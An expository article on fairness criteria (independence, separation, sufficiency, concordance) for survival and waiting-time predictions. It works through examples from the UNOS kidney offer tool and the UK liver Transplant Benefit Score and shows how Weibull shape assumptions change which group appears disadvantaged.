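# Fairness criteria for survival and waiting-time predictions in clinical decision support, and the effect of Weibull assumptions

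## What survival models predict and how group fairness is defined

Survival analysis studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or the offer of an organ. Hospitals use survival models in clinical decision support, which is software that shows doctors predictions when they make decisions. If those predictions are worse for older patients, women or Black patients, decisions about those patients may be worse too, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed several criteria for detecting this. Most of their work concerns yes/no predictions. Waiting times are harder to handle, partly because some patients leave observation before the event happens. To simplify the calculations, many analysts assume that the times, or the predictions, follow a Weibull distribution, a two-parameter curve long used in engineering and medicine. The effect on a fairness comparison depends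 on whether they apply this assumption to the times or to the predictions.

### The kidney offer tool

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) is a nonprofit that has long run much of the US organ-matching system under a government contract. When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, transplant programs receive offers for particular candidates through UNOS's DonorNet software and accept or refuse each one. A surgeon who refuses a kidney risks that no equally good one will arrive while the patient is still well enough to receive it. Until recently, according to UNOS's *Predicting the future to help patients today*, transplant teams had no reliable way to estimate how long the wait for such a kidney would be.

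UNOS and the contractor Accenture Federal Services built a tool to supply the estimate. According to UNOS's *Available now* (2023), the surgeon sees the predicted times by which 50% and 90% of similar patients will have had another offer, and the candidate's risk of dying during the wait. The surgeon can ask about future kidneys with a kidney donor profile index (KDPI) below 50 or below 30. The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean better organs.

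UNOS defines the time to next offer as the time until the candidate is first in line for another kidney of the same quality, counting only time when the candidate is actively registered. The mortality figure is the probability that the candidate dies before that predicted time if this kidney goes to someone else. An accompanying graph shows predicted survival over the next three years without a transplant.

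*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) explains that two separate models produce these numbers. A log-logistic accelerated failure time model predicts the wait from seven characteristics of the candidate, and a Cox proportional hazards model predicts mortality from ten. Neither model uses the other's output as an input. The waiting-time inputs include blood type, time on dialysis, the candidate's position on the list for the specific kidney, and a measure of how many donors the candidate's immune system would reject, with an adjustment for geography. The mortality inputs include age, diabetes, body mass index and time on dialysis. The Cox model counts both death and removal from the list for being too sick to transplant as mortality.

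Telukunta and colleagues say that the waiting-time predictions do not depend on a candidate's demographic group. The model's seven inputs do not explicitly include demographic group, but one of them, the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, depends partly on age, as the same paper notes. Age therefore enters the waiting-time model indirectly, and an auditor who read only the variable names would miss it.

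The paper reproduces the tool's output for ten potential recipients of one kidney, and the predictions clearly differ by age. The three candidates under 55 have predicted waits of 6 to 10 months and a risk of death of 1% or 2%. The seven candidates aged 68 and over have predicted waits of 19 to 33 months and risks between 16% and 35%. A 72-year-old woman with a predicted wait of 21 months and an 18% risk received the kidney. Ten people on one donor's list don't prove anything about the tool in general, but they illustrate what a fairness audit has to work with, which is two predictions per candidate and a difference between groups that may be medically justified.

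Fifteen transplant programs piloted the tool in 2022. UNOS's *Predictive analytics* reports that their acceptance rate rose from 16.8% to 19.7% on offers viewed through the mobile version of DonorNet, though a before-and-after rise could have many causes. UNOS also found an increase in a risk-adjusted comparison with a matched control group, but it doesn't give the size of that effect. Its account from before the national launch said only that the pilot had shown no unintended effects on acceptance rates or response times. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers*, 53 transplant professionals judged systematically altered offers online. Seeing the predictions brought their decisions closer together and made them more confident. This doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, and if the predictions are skewed for one group, greater agreement and confidence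 could make things worse for that group.

National use began on 18 January 2023, and the desktop version followed on 7 February 2024. By then UNOS had updated the model. UNOS's *Now available* (2024) explains that the waiting-time predictions now use each hospital's past offer rates and are longer than before for most offers. UNOS did not name the statistical family of the new version, so the log-logistic description may apply only to the original. The tool was still available in August 2026. In January, UNOS (2026) said it would keep maintaining UNet, the system that contains DonorNet, under a contract extension ending no later than 29 December 2026, but did not say who would maintain it after that.

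### Event times, censoring and hazards

T is a patient's event time, counted from a starting point such as joining the waiting list. The data don't include T for every patient. Suppose a candidate joins the list in January and is still waiting when UNOS extracts its data in March of the next year. Her event time is censored, meaning we know only that T exceeds 14 months. *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual setup, in which every patient has an event time and a censoring time, and the record holds whichever comes first, with a marker showing which it was. Dropping censored patients would bias the results towards short waits, because people with long waits are the most likely to still be waiting when the data end.

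The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The name is misleading for waiting times, where "surviving" means going without an offer and a curve that drops quickly is better for patients.

The hazard h(t) is the rate of the event at time t among those who have not yet had it. If the hazard of an offer is 0.05 per month, about 5% of the candidates still waiting will receive one in the coming month. The hazard and the survival function each determine the other, because S(t) equals exp(-H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from zero to t. A constant hazard of 0.05 per month adds up to 0.6 over a year, and exp(-0.6) is 0.55, so 55% of candidates would still be waiting after twelve months.

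### The Weibull distribution and its rivals

A Weibull distribution has a shape k and a scale λ, and these formulas follow from them:

- survival function: S(t) = exp(-(t/λ)^k)
- hazard: h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k-1)
- median: λ(ln 2)^(1/k)
- mean: λΓ(1+1/k), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions

The scale stretches the time axis. Whatever the shape, 37% of patients are still event-free at time λ, because S(λ) = exp(-1).

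The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes over time. When k is below 1, the hazard starts high and falls, as the hazard of death often does once a patient has survived the first days after major surgery. When k equals 1, the hazard is constant, so a candidate who has waited two years is no closer to an offer than one who joined the list yesterday. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it tends to for death from a progressive disease and would for kidney offers under rules that give people more priority the longer they wait.

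Even when the scale λ is fixed, the shape k strongly affects the median and mean waiting times. With λ = 20 months and k = 0.5, the median is 9.6 months and the mean is 40, because a minority of patients wait for an extremely long time. The median is 13.9 and the mean 20 at k = 1, and they are 16.7 and 17.7 at k = 2. If two groups have different shapes, an auditor who compares their means and one who compares their medians could therefore disagree about which group waits longer.

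The fitted k describes a group's hazard, which can fall over time even when each individual's hazard is constant. For example, suppose half the candidates in a group are easy to match, with a constant hazard of 0.2 per month, and half are hard to match, with a constant hazard of 0.02 per month. The group's average hazard starts at 0.11. After a year, most of the easy-to-match candidates have left, so the average among those remaining is about 0.04. A Weibull model fitted to this group would have k below 1, which could be misread as evidence that each candidate's prospects decline with time.

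Survival models commonly include patient characteristics in one of two ways. The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio of two groups' hazards is the same at all times. If diabetes doubles the hazard of death in the first month, it also doubles it in the thirtieth. The model writes the hazard as h0(t)·exp(b·x), where x stands for the patient's characteristics, b for their weights, and h0(t) for a baseline hazard that can take any form. An accelerated failure time model instead assumes that patient characteristics multiply the event time by a constant factor. If a blood type makes the median wait 1.5 times as long, it also makes the 90th-percentile wait 1.5 times as long.

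These are different assumptions, and most distributions can satisfy at most one. The Weibull satisfies both, provided that k is the same for everyone. Its hazard is k·t^(k-1)/λ^k, so multiplying λ by a factor c multiplies every event time by c and divides the hazard by c^k at every time t. With k = 1.5, for example, doubling everyone's wait cuts the hazard to 35% of its former value. Only the Weibull family, which includes the constant-hazard case, has both properties. This is convenient because one fitted model yields both hazard ratios and time ratios, but neither description holds when two groups have different values of k.

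The log-logistic distribution behind the original waiting-time model has the survival function S(t) = 1/(1+(t/α)^β), where α is the median and β controls the spread. Its hazard is (β/α)(t/α)^(β-1)/(1+(t/α)^β). When β is above 1, the hazard rises to a peak and then declines, which no Weibull hazard can do. This shape may suit organ offers well, because new candidates have little priority at first and then gain it, while those still waiting after many years are mostly people who match few donors. The log-logistic allows accelerated failure times but not proportional hazards. The hazard depends less on α as time passes, so the hazard ratio between two groups with the same β approaches 1.

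The choice between the two families is easy to underestimate because they can agree on everything the surgeon sees. Under a log-logistic wait with α = 20 months and β = 2, half of the patients have an offer by month 20 and 90% by month 60. A Weibull with k = 1.09 and λ = 28 months gives the same two percentages, which are the ones the tool displays. Yet 6% of patients have an offer within five months under the log-logistic, against 14% under the Weibull. After ten years, 2.7% are still waiting under the log-logistic and 0.7% under the Weibull. The log-logistic hazard peaks at month 20 and then falls, while the Weibull hazard keeps rising slowly.

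### One patient's event time and a group's predictions

In their audit, Telukunta and colleagues assume that the tool's predictions follow a Weibull distribution, which they use to compute scores of how far apart two groups are. Neither of the models they describe is itself a Weibull model. The log-logistic is a different distribution, and a Cox model is equivalent to a Weibull model only if its baseline hazard has the Weibull form.

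The distribution of predictions across a group differs from the event-time distribution that the formulas above describe, but the two are easy to confuse because both have a shape and a scale and are measured in months. The event-time distribution expresses uncertainty about when the event will occur for one patient, or for any patient in a group whose members the model does not distinguish. To get a distribution of predictions, one reduces each patient to a single number, such as the predicted median wait, and looks at how those numbers vary across the group.

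An example with six invented candidates shows how much the two can differ. Each candidate's waiting time follows a Weibull distribution, with shape parameter k = 1 in group A and k = 2 in group B.

| Candidate | Shape k | Scale λ (months) | Predicted median wait (months) | Chance of still waiting at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 8.7 | 6 | 6% |
| A2 | 1 | 17.3 | 12 | 25% |
| A3 | 1 | 26.0 | 18 | 40% |
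| B1 | 2 | 7.2 | 6 | under 0.1% |
| B2 | 2 | 14.4 | 12 | 6% |
| B3 | 2 | 21.6 | 18 | 29% |

The predicted medians are 6, 12 and 18 months in both groups, so any comparison of them will show no difference between A and B. But the average chance of still waiting after two years is 24% in group A and 12% in group B. Also predicting, for each patient, the time by which 90% of similar patients have an offer would have revealed this difference. That time is 40 months for patients like A2 and 22 months for patients like B2.

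Predictions can also vary much less than actual waits. Suppose every candidate in a group has a predicted median wait of 12 months, give or take a week. A Weibull distribution fitted to those predictions will have a very large shape parameter k. If k described the event times, the hazard of an offer would rise steeply around month 12. But here k reflects only how similar the candidates' predicted medians are, and their actual waits may be spread over years.

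Even if patients' waiting times follow a Weibull distribution, the predicted waiting times across a group may not, and vice versa. In an accelerated failure time model, the predicted median is a constant times exp(b·x), so the spread of predictions across a group depends only on how x varies among its members. A group with four common blood types and two typical lengths of dialysis could give predictions in several clumps, even if each member's wait followed a Weibull curve. Assuming that waiting times are Weibull is therefore separate from assuming that predicted waiting times are, and evidence for one assumption is not evidence for the other. Telukunta and colleagues defend their choice partly by citing the Weibull's long use in kidney transplantation and in survival studies of other diseases. Where those studies fitted the curve to patients' event times, they offer little support for using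 it on a tool's predictions.

### Three criteria for a yes/no outcome

Some definitions of fairness compare similar individuals, which requires a measure of how similar two patients are. Others trace how group membership causally affects a prediction, which requires a causal diagram that people may never agree on. Sonabend and colleagues choose group criteria because these need neither, and clinical audits mostly do the same. However, a tool can satisfy a group criterion on average and still treat particular patients badly.

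Let R be the prediction, Y the outcome and G the patient's group. There are three standard criteria:

- Independence: predictions have the same distribution in every group, or P(R | G) = P(R).
- Separation: predictions have the same distribution in every group among patients with the same outcome, or P(R | Y, G) = P(R | Y).
- Sufficiency: patients with the same prediction have the same outcome distribution in every group, or P(Y | R, G) = P(Y | R).

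In another invented example, a tool assesses 100 older and 100 younger candidates and flags those likely to die within three years without a transplant. Forty of the older candidates and 20 of the younger die. Among the older candidates, 36 of the 60 flagged die, and 4 of the 40 not flagged die. Among the younger candidates, 12 of the 20 flagged die, and 8 of the 80 not flagged die.

This tool satisfies sufficiency exactly, because a flag means a 60% risk of death and no flag means 10%, whatever the patient's age. A surgeon would probably call that fair, since the flag can be read without adjusting for age. But the tool fails independence, because it flags 60% of the older group and 20% of the younger. It also fails separation. Among candidates who died, it had flagged 36 of 40 older ones (90%) and only 12 of 20 younger ones (60%), so it was four times as likely to miss a younger candidate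 who died. Among those who survived, it had wrongly flagged 40% of the older and 10% of the younger.

If the tool were rebuilt to flag 80% of future deaths and 20% of survivors in both groups, it would satisfy separation. It would flag 44 older candidates, of whom 32 die, and 32 younger ones, of whom 16 die. A flag would therefore mean a 73% risk of death for an older candidate and a 50% risk for a younger one, and a surgeon who assumed it meant the same risk in both groups would misjudge the risk for at least one of them.

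No change to the tool's design avoids this, apart from two extreme cases. If a group's death rate is p, and the tool flags a share a of deaths and a share b of survivors, then the odds of death among flagged patients are (a/b) times p/(1-p). Separation requires a and b to be the same across groups, so if p differs, the odds differ too, and a flag indicates a different risk of death in each group. The same happens among unflagged patients, with (1-a)/(1-b) in place of a/b. The exceptions are a tool that makes no mistakes and one that is always wrong.

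Independence also conflicts with separation and sufficiency when the groups have different death rates. The tool flags a share b + p(a-b) of each group. Under separation, a and b are equal across groups, so if p differs, the shares can match only if a = b. The tool would then flag the dying no more often than the survivors, which would make it useless. Under sufficiency, flagged patients have the same risk in both groups, and so do unflagged patients. If the tool also flags equal shares of both groups, their overall death rates must be equal. Because those rates differ, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing proofs published in 2017 by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

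These results concern exact equality. When two groups' death rates are close, a tool can nearly satisfy all three criteria at once, and the choice among them hardly matters. The choice matters most when the groups' risks are far apart, and age groups in kidney transplantation are a very clear example.

Sonabend and colleagues name two further difficulties in moving from a yes/no flag to a waiting time. Some outcomes are censored, and a survival model predicts a whole distribution. The prediction can be reduced to whether the event happens by a fixed horizon, such as three years. Sonabend and colleagues accept this when the horizon coincides with the moment someone makes the decision, but they say it usually does not. A single horizon suits the kidney tool poorly because its risk of death runs up to each candidate's own predicted next offer. In the list of ten recipients, that horizon was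 6 months for one candidate and 33 months for another.

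## Choosing which predicted quantity to compare between groups

Independence, separation and sufficiency all compare a prediction R between groups. But a survival model predicts a whole curve for each patient, so an auditor first has to choose a number from the curve to use as R. Two groups can match on one number and differ widely on another, and the choice can determine which group looks worse off.

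### Two groups with the same median wait

Suppose all candidates in group A share one predicted waiting-time distribution, and all candidates in group B share another. Both are Weibull distributions with a median of 12 months, but the shape k is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The survival function is S(t) = 2^(-(t/12)^k), which equals one half at 12 months for any k.

| Quantity | Group A (k = 1) | Group B (k = 2) | Worse off |
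|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 12 months | 12 months | Neither |
| Chance of an offer within 3 months | 15.9% | 4.2% | B |
| Chance of still waiting at 24 months | 25% | 6.25% | A |
| Mean wait | 17.3 months | 12.8 months | A |
| Restricted mean wait, up to 12 months | 8.66 months | 9.72 months | B |

The restricted mean is the average event-free time up to a chosen horizon, or the area under the survival function to that point. With a 12-month horizon, a candidate who gets an offer in month 5 counts as 5 months, and anyone still waiting at month 12 counts as 12 months. Group B has the longer restricted mean at this horizon because few of its members get early offers, but Group A has the longer ordinary mean because a quarter of its members wait more than two years. As the auditor lengthens the horizon, the order of the restricted means reverses between 21 and 22 months.

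Comparing hazards gives yet another result. Group A's hazard of an offer is constant at 0.058 per month, while group B's rises in proportion to time, so the ratio of B's hazard to A's at month t is t/6. Group B's hazard is less than a fifth of group A's for about the first month, equal to it at month 6, and four times as high by month 24.

All of these figures are correct, so an auditor could honestly report that the groups are equal, that group A is disadvantaged or that group B is, depending on which one they chose. Rescaling one group's waits doesn't remove this disagreement. Lengthening every wait in group B by 36% would make the means equal but raise group B's median to 16.3 months, compared with 12 in group A.

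### Matching the number to the decision

The median suits a surgeon who is deciding whether to refuse a kidney and wants to know how long a typical candidate would wait for the next one. But it doesn't show how long the waits above it are. If the half of a group that waits longer waited 13 years instead of 13 months, the median would stay the same. The kidney tool's second figure, the time by which 90% of similar patients have an offer, gives some information about these longer waits.

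A risk by a horizon is more useful when a particular date matters. A candidate who will probably need dialysis in three months and hopes to avoid it needs to know the chance of an offer by then. In the example, that chance is almost four times as high in group A as in group B. Organisations also report waits in this form. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, about 70% of patients joining the elective list for a liver alone had received a transplant within two years. Two groups could both match that figure and still have quite different waits. Leaving aside deaths and removals from the list, the median would be 13.8 months if waits followed a Weibull distribution with k = 1, and 18.2 months with k = 2.

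Risks are comparable only over the same horizon, but the kidney tool calculates each candidate's risk of death over their own predicted wait. If two candidates had the same constant hazard of death, 1% per month, but predicted waits of 6 and 33 months, the tool would display risks of 6% and 28%. A surgeon may well want this number because it describes what a refusal would mean for the patient. An auditor who wants to know whether the mortality model treats age groups alike should compare risks over a common period.

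The mean is useful when a decision depends on the total waiting time across patients. A dialysis unit that will treat 100 candidates until they get an offer should plan for about 1,730 patient-months if they come from group A and 1,280 if they come from group B. If the unit is budgeting only for the coming year, it should use the mean restricted to 12 months, and group B then needs more patient-months than group A (972 against 866). The ordinary mean is also harder to estimate, because a quarter of group A's mean comes from waiting after month 24, when a typical dataset has few patients left.

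The hazard matters when a patient has already waited. Among candidates who have waited a year, the chance of an offer in the next three months is 15.9% in group A, the same as for new candidates. In group B it is 32%, up from 4.2% for new candidates. Refusing a kidney is therefore riskier in group B for new candidates, but riskier in group A for those who have waited a year.

### When a shared shape makes one number enough

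If both groups have the same k, most of this difficulty disappears. The groups can then differ only in the scale λ, and each quantity moves in one direction as λ grows. The mean, the median and every other percentile are constant multiples of λ, so they rise with it. The restricted mean also rises, because a larger λ raises the survival function at every time after zero. The chance of the event by any given time falls, and so does the hazard at that time.

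If two groups' Weibull distributions have the same shape, comparing the groups reduces to comparing one number, λ. Each of these quantities always rises or always falls with λ, so it takes a given value at only one λ. Two groups that agree on any one quantity therefore have the same λ, the same survival function and the same value of all the others. If they disagree, the same group has the longer wait whichever quantity is compared. The shared shape is an assumption to check against the data when fitting the model.

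The size of the gap still depends on the quantity compared. With k = 1 and medians of 12 and 18 months, the groups' chances of an offer within 3 months are 15.9% and 10.9%, a gap of 5 percentage points. Within 24 months they are 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points. A hospital that tolerates differences of up to 10 points would therefore accept the model if it compared chances at 3 months but reject it if it compared them at 24 months.

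Real groups also contain patients with different scales, so two groups can have the same average predicted median but different average risks. Suppose k is 1 for everyone, all candidates in one group have a predicted median of 12 months, and the other group is split evenly between medians of 6 and 18 months. The average predicted median is 12 months in both groups, but the average chance of an offer within 3 months is 15.9% in the uniform group and 20.1% in the mixed one. If the whole distribution of predicted medians is the same in both groups, the distributions of risks, means and hazards also match, because with a shared k the same formula converts every patient's median into each of these quantities. An auditor testing independence can then use whichever quantity is convenient, provided the test compares distributions and not just averages.

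When two groups' Weibull distributions have different shape parameters k, equality on one quantity implies little about the others. Their survival functions cross exactly once after time zero, because (t/λA)^kA = (t/λB)^kB has a single positive solution. Groups with equal risks at one horizon therefore have unequal risks at every other horizon. If both median waits are fixed at 12 months and only group B's k varies, group B's chance of an offer within 3 months can be anything between 0 and 50%, and its mean wait can be anything from about 11.8 months upwards.

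If two groups agree on both percentiles that the kidney tool displays, they agree at every percentile, as long as both distributions really are Weibull. This is because, for a Weibull distribution, ln(-ln S(t)) equals k·ln t - k·ln λ, which is a straight line when plotted against ln t, and two straight lines that share two points are the same line.

### The five-year horizon in UK liver allocation

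Surgeons use the kidney tool for advice, but in the UK a predicted quantity determines which patient on the elective list is offered most livers from brain-dead adult donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the calculation, which the organisation introduced in March 2018. For each patient and each available liver, statistical models predict one survival curve with the transplant and one without it. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the areas under the two curves over five years, which makes it a difference between two restricted means. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

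Public explanations have sometimes described a different quantity. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, told patients that the algorithm compares their chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, gives the same description. Someone who would die after six months without a transplant and someone who would die after four and a half years both have no chance of being alive at five years without one. But the areas under their survival curves differ by four years, and the score takes that into account.

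NHS Blood and Transplant chose the benefit score after simulating a year of allocation with 1,287 patients registered in 2013 and 629 donors. Under the existing rules, 93 patients died or became too ill for a transplant, and the expected survival of the whole group totalled 4,581 patient-years. Giving each liver to the patient with the shortest predicted survival without it, a rule based purely on need, reduced the number who died or became too ill to 48 and raised the total to 5,187 patient-years. Ranking patients by predicted survival after transplantation resulted in 95 such patients and 4,779 patient-years. The benefit score also resulted in 48 and had the highest total, 5,262 patient-years, but this was only 75 patient-years (1.4%) more than under the need rule.

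The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. In an invented example, with constant hazards of death to keep the arithmetic simple, an older patient would live for an average of 1 year without a transplant and 15 years with one. A younger patient would live for an average of 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one. Over a lifetime, the older patient gains 14 years and the younger one 37. Over five years, the older patient gains 3.3 years and the younger one 2.3, so the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient gains more only if the horizon is longer than about 11 years.

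The ranking in this example depends on the horizon even though all four survival curves are Weibull with k = 1. The shared-shape result covers comparisons of one survival distribution per patient or group. A benefit score is the difference between two survival distributions, so each patient has two scale parameters, and two patients with equal scores at one horizon can have different scores at another.

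Narayanan and colleagues argue that the real score behaves much like this. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival within the five-year window is around 4.5 years for most patient groups. The half of the score meant to measure the transplant's value therefore hardly varies, and the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one. Younger patients tend to have longer predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers their scores. The similar results for need and benefit in the simulation fit this explanation. No patient can score more than five years, although CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that US recipients of livers from living donors can expect to gain 13 years or more.

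In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group had warned that a five-year cap would underestimate the years of life gained by younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues reproduce its submission. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. The "four times" in the headline seems to refer to the growth of the gap, not the ratio of the waits. These averages can't show how much of the increase is due to the cap, because the scheme also replaced regional offering with national offering.

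The developers chose five years because they had the data for it, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Survival without a transplant was hard to estimate even that far ahead, because few patients are still waiting after two years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). For an update of the score, the organisation's statisticians therefore replaced the baseline survival curve with a simulated one, based partly on other registries. The survival predictions come from Cox models, but the original version also used a Weibull model of the time to transplantation. Patients who received transplants had left the waiting-list data when they were unusually ill, and the statisticians used weights from the Weibull model to correct for this.

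A longer horizon would make the score depend more on these assumptions. Consider two Weibull curves for survival on the list, with shapes of 0.9 and 1.1, that both pass through 60% at two years. At one year they give 76% and 79%, a difference that might not be detectable in a modest dataset. At five years they give 31% and 25%, and at ten years 11% and 5%. This is an argument against a very long horizon, though it applies less to survival after transplantation, where follow-up continues for longer. *NLOS Review* (2025), a statement signed by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, and six other patient organisations, notes that more data are now available. The groups asked for more weight on years of life gained beyond the cap.

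The official replies defended the scheme mainly by citing its effect on deaths. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the priority must be to stop patients dying on the list and to transplant those most in need. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, said that the algorithm could be changed but that favouring one group would always disadvantage another. The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly after the scheme began and that survival after listing improved. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that better measurement of need and the move to national offering explain the improvement.

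Neither reply justifies five years as a measure of benefit. McGowan defends ranking by need, which gives no weight to the years a patient might live after the transplant. Menon is right that any change makes someone worse off while livers are scarce, but so did the original choice of a five-year horizon.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, after concern that patients with liver cancer were receiving few offers. The 2021 plan for that update kept the five-year definition. A formal review of the whole scheme in 2025 seems to have favoured changing the score's goal over lengthening its horizon. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review from that September, supports the draft's recommendations to adopt a needs-based score that includes quality of life and to stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Such a score might help younger patients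 who are as ill as older ones, but it would still not count the decades they stand to gain. If it used the risk of death, it would also need a time horizon, since the patient most likely to die within three months may not be the one most likely to die within a year.

These changes had not reached the allocation rules by the end of 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force from 3 October, still ranked most elective patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which included age among its 16 patient characteristics. The organisation's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that its statisticians were still examining the likely impact of the recommendations in November. In December, its medical director for transplantation, Manas (2025), wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that the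 liver specialist Ian Rowe and the statistician Lisa Mumford would lead the next stage, implementation.

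## Choosing a fairness criterion when some event times are unobserved

After picking a predicted quantity, an auditor decides whether to require independence, separation or sufficiency. Independence involves only the predictions, so an auditor can check it even for candidates who joined the waiting list yesterday. Separation and sufficiency also involve the actual event time T, which is unknown for anyone still waiting. *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* (Do, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason separation is hard to extend to survival models. Auditors commonly get around the problem by comparing pairs of patients when it is known who had the event first, or by estimating what share of a group has had the event by a given time.

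### Independence as equal average survival curves

For independence, Do and colleagues average the predicted survival functions of all patients in each group and require the averages to agree at every time:

S̄A(t) = S̄B(t) for all t ≥ 0

They measure violations by the largest difference between the groups' average curves. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) instead uses the largest gap at each time between any group's average and the population average. This makes the score depend on group sizes. Suppose the average predicted survival at three years is 60% in one group and 40% in the other. If the groups are equally large, the population average is 50% and the largest gap is 10 points. If the second group makes up a tenth of the population, the population average is 58% and the largest gap is 18 points, although the two groups are still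 20 points apart.

Two groups can have the same average predicted curve but different distributions of individual predictions. Suppose both groups have the earlier half-and-half mix of easy-to-match and hard-to-match candidates, with hazards of 0.2 and 0.02 per month, and the tool can distinguish the two kinds of candidate only in group A. In group A, it predicts a 9% chance of still waiting after a year for easy-to-match candidates and 79% for hard-to-match ones. In group B, it predicts 44% for everyone. The average curves are identical at every t, so an auditor who wants independence in the full sense has to compare the distribution of predictions at each time as well as the average.

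Do and colleagues favour independence partly because health records are often less complete and cover less time for minority patients, and a model trained on them can reproduce those defects in its predictions. They acknowledge that the criterion does not allow for diseases that affect groups differently. This is a serious problem in kidney transplantation, where a mortality model that satisfied independence across age groups would have to overstate the risk for most 40-year-olds or understate it for most 70-year-olds.

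### Separation as correct ordering

The concordance index is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient with the earlier event. A pair is comparable if the data show whose event came first. Suppose one patient dies in month 5 and a second leaves observation alive in month 14. The first patient died earlier, so the pair counts. If a third patient leaves observation alive in month 3, we can't tell whether the first or third died earlier, so that pair is excluded.

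Auditors have several ways of restricting the index to a group. Let Ri and Rj be the predicted risks of two patients, Ti and Tj their event times, and Gi and Gj their groups:

- overall concordance: P(Ri > Rj | Ti < Tj)
- within-group concordance for A: P(Ri > Rj | Ti < Tj, Gi = A, Gj = A)
- pooled concordance for A: P(Ri > Rj | Ti < Tj, Gi = A)
- cross-group concordance, A first: P(Ri > Rj | Ti < Tj, Gi = A, Gj = B)

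The pooled version for group A uses pairs in which a group A patient had the event before another patient, who can be from any group. Do and colleagues show why the choice matters with an invented example, in which a model orders patients perfectly within each of two groups but underestimates everyone's risk in group 2. Within-group concordance is 1.0 in both groups, so an auditor who checked only this measure would find no disparity. Pooled concordance is 0.93 for group 1 and 0.64 for group 2. Group 2's pooled figure includes its perfectly ordered within-group pairs, so the model must have correctly ordered fewer than 64% of the pairs in which a group 2 patient had the event before a group 1 patient.

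Pooled concordance can also hide poor performance within a small group. In a second example from the same paper, within-group concordance is 0.95 for a large group and 0.53 for a small one, so the model ranks members of the small group against each other barely better than chance. The pooled figures are closer, at 0.89 and 0.82, because most of the small group's pairs are with members of the large one. Do and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both pooled and within-group concordance.

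Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) developed the cross-group version in *Towards Fair Predictions*. They prove that overall concordance is an average of the within-group and cross-group concordances, each weighted by its share of the comparable pairs, so a rare type of pair has little influence. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and the member of B has the earlier event in 90% of cross-group pairs. A model that correctly orders 30% of the pairs where the member of A has the earlier event, and 80% of all other pairs, still has an overall concordance of 0.775. Which pairs are comparable also depends on who is censored and when, so they provide a version that weights pairs to correct for this.

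Papers also use the same name for measures that count different pairs. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, measure "concordance imparity", the largest difference between groups' concordance. Their algorithm counts every comparable pair that includes a group member, regardless of whose event came first. Do and colleagues equate concordance imparity with their pooled measure, which counts only pairs where the group member's event came first. Wang and colleagues describe concordance imparity as a measure of accuracy within each group. An auditor who reads that a model has low concordance imparity should check which pairs were counted.

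All of these measures belong under separation because they condition on what actually happened, but they condition only on the order of two events, not on the event times themselves. Cross-group concordance can therefore differ even when separation holds exactly. For example, suppose a tool gives a high risk score to patients who will die within a year and a random lower score to everyone else. In group A, half the patients die in year one and half in year three, while everyone in group B dies in year two. Separation holds because the scores depend on the event time in the same way in both groups. But the tool correctly orders every pair in which the group A patient dies first and only half of those in which the group B patient does, because its scores don't distinguish deaths in year two from deaths in year three.

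### Cross-group concordance in real data

Wang and colleagues first tried the cross-group measure on 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over. Researchers had collected the data to study whether free light chains, a type of protein in the blood, predict death. A Cox model that included sex ordered 80% of the pairs correctly when a man died before a woman, but only 43% when a woman died before a man, which is worse than chance. When Wang and colleagues removed sex from the model, the figures became 64% and 63%. Within-group concordance stayed at about 60% for men and 67% for women, so the usual check would have shown no change.

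This result holds because adding a positive constant to every man's score can only move men up relative to women. Concordance for men-first pairs therefore rises or stays the same, while concordance for women-first pairs falls or stays the same. The order within each sex doesn't change. Wang and colleagues derive the trade-off for lognormal event times, but the argument doesn't depend on the distribution.

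Leaving out sex works only if the other inputs don't reveal it. To show this, Wang and colleagues altered the data by raising one light-chain measurement by 1 and lowering the other by 1 for every woman. The model without sex then had cross-group concordances of 0.77 and 0.46, nearly as far apart as when sex was an input.

The second test used three long-running US heart studies to predict stroke within ten years. A Cox model had similar within-group concordance for Black participants (0.72) and White participants (0.75). In pairs of one Black and one White participant, it ordered 83% correctly when the Black participant had the earlier stroke, but only 62% when the White participant did. An accelerated failure time model had a smaller gap (75% against 57%), but it was less accurate than the Cox model on every type of pair. Using it would benefit nobody, so an auditor shouldn't choose a model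 by the size of the gap alone.

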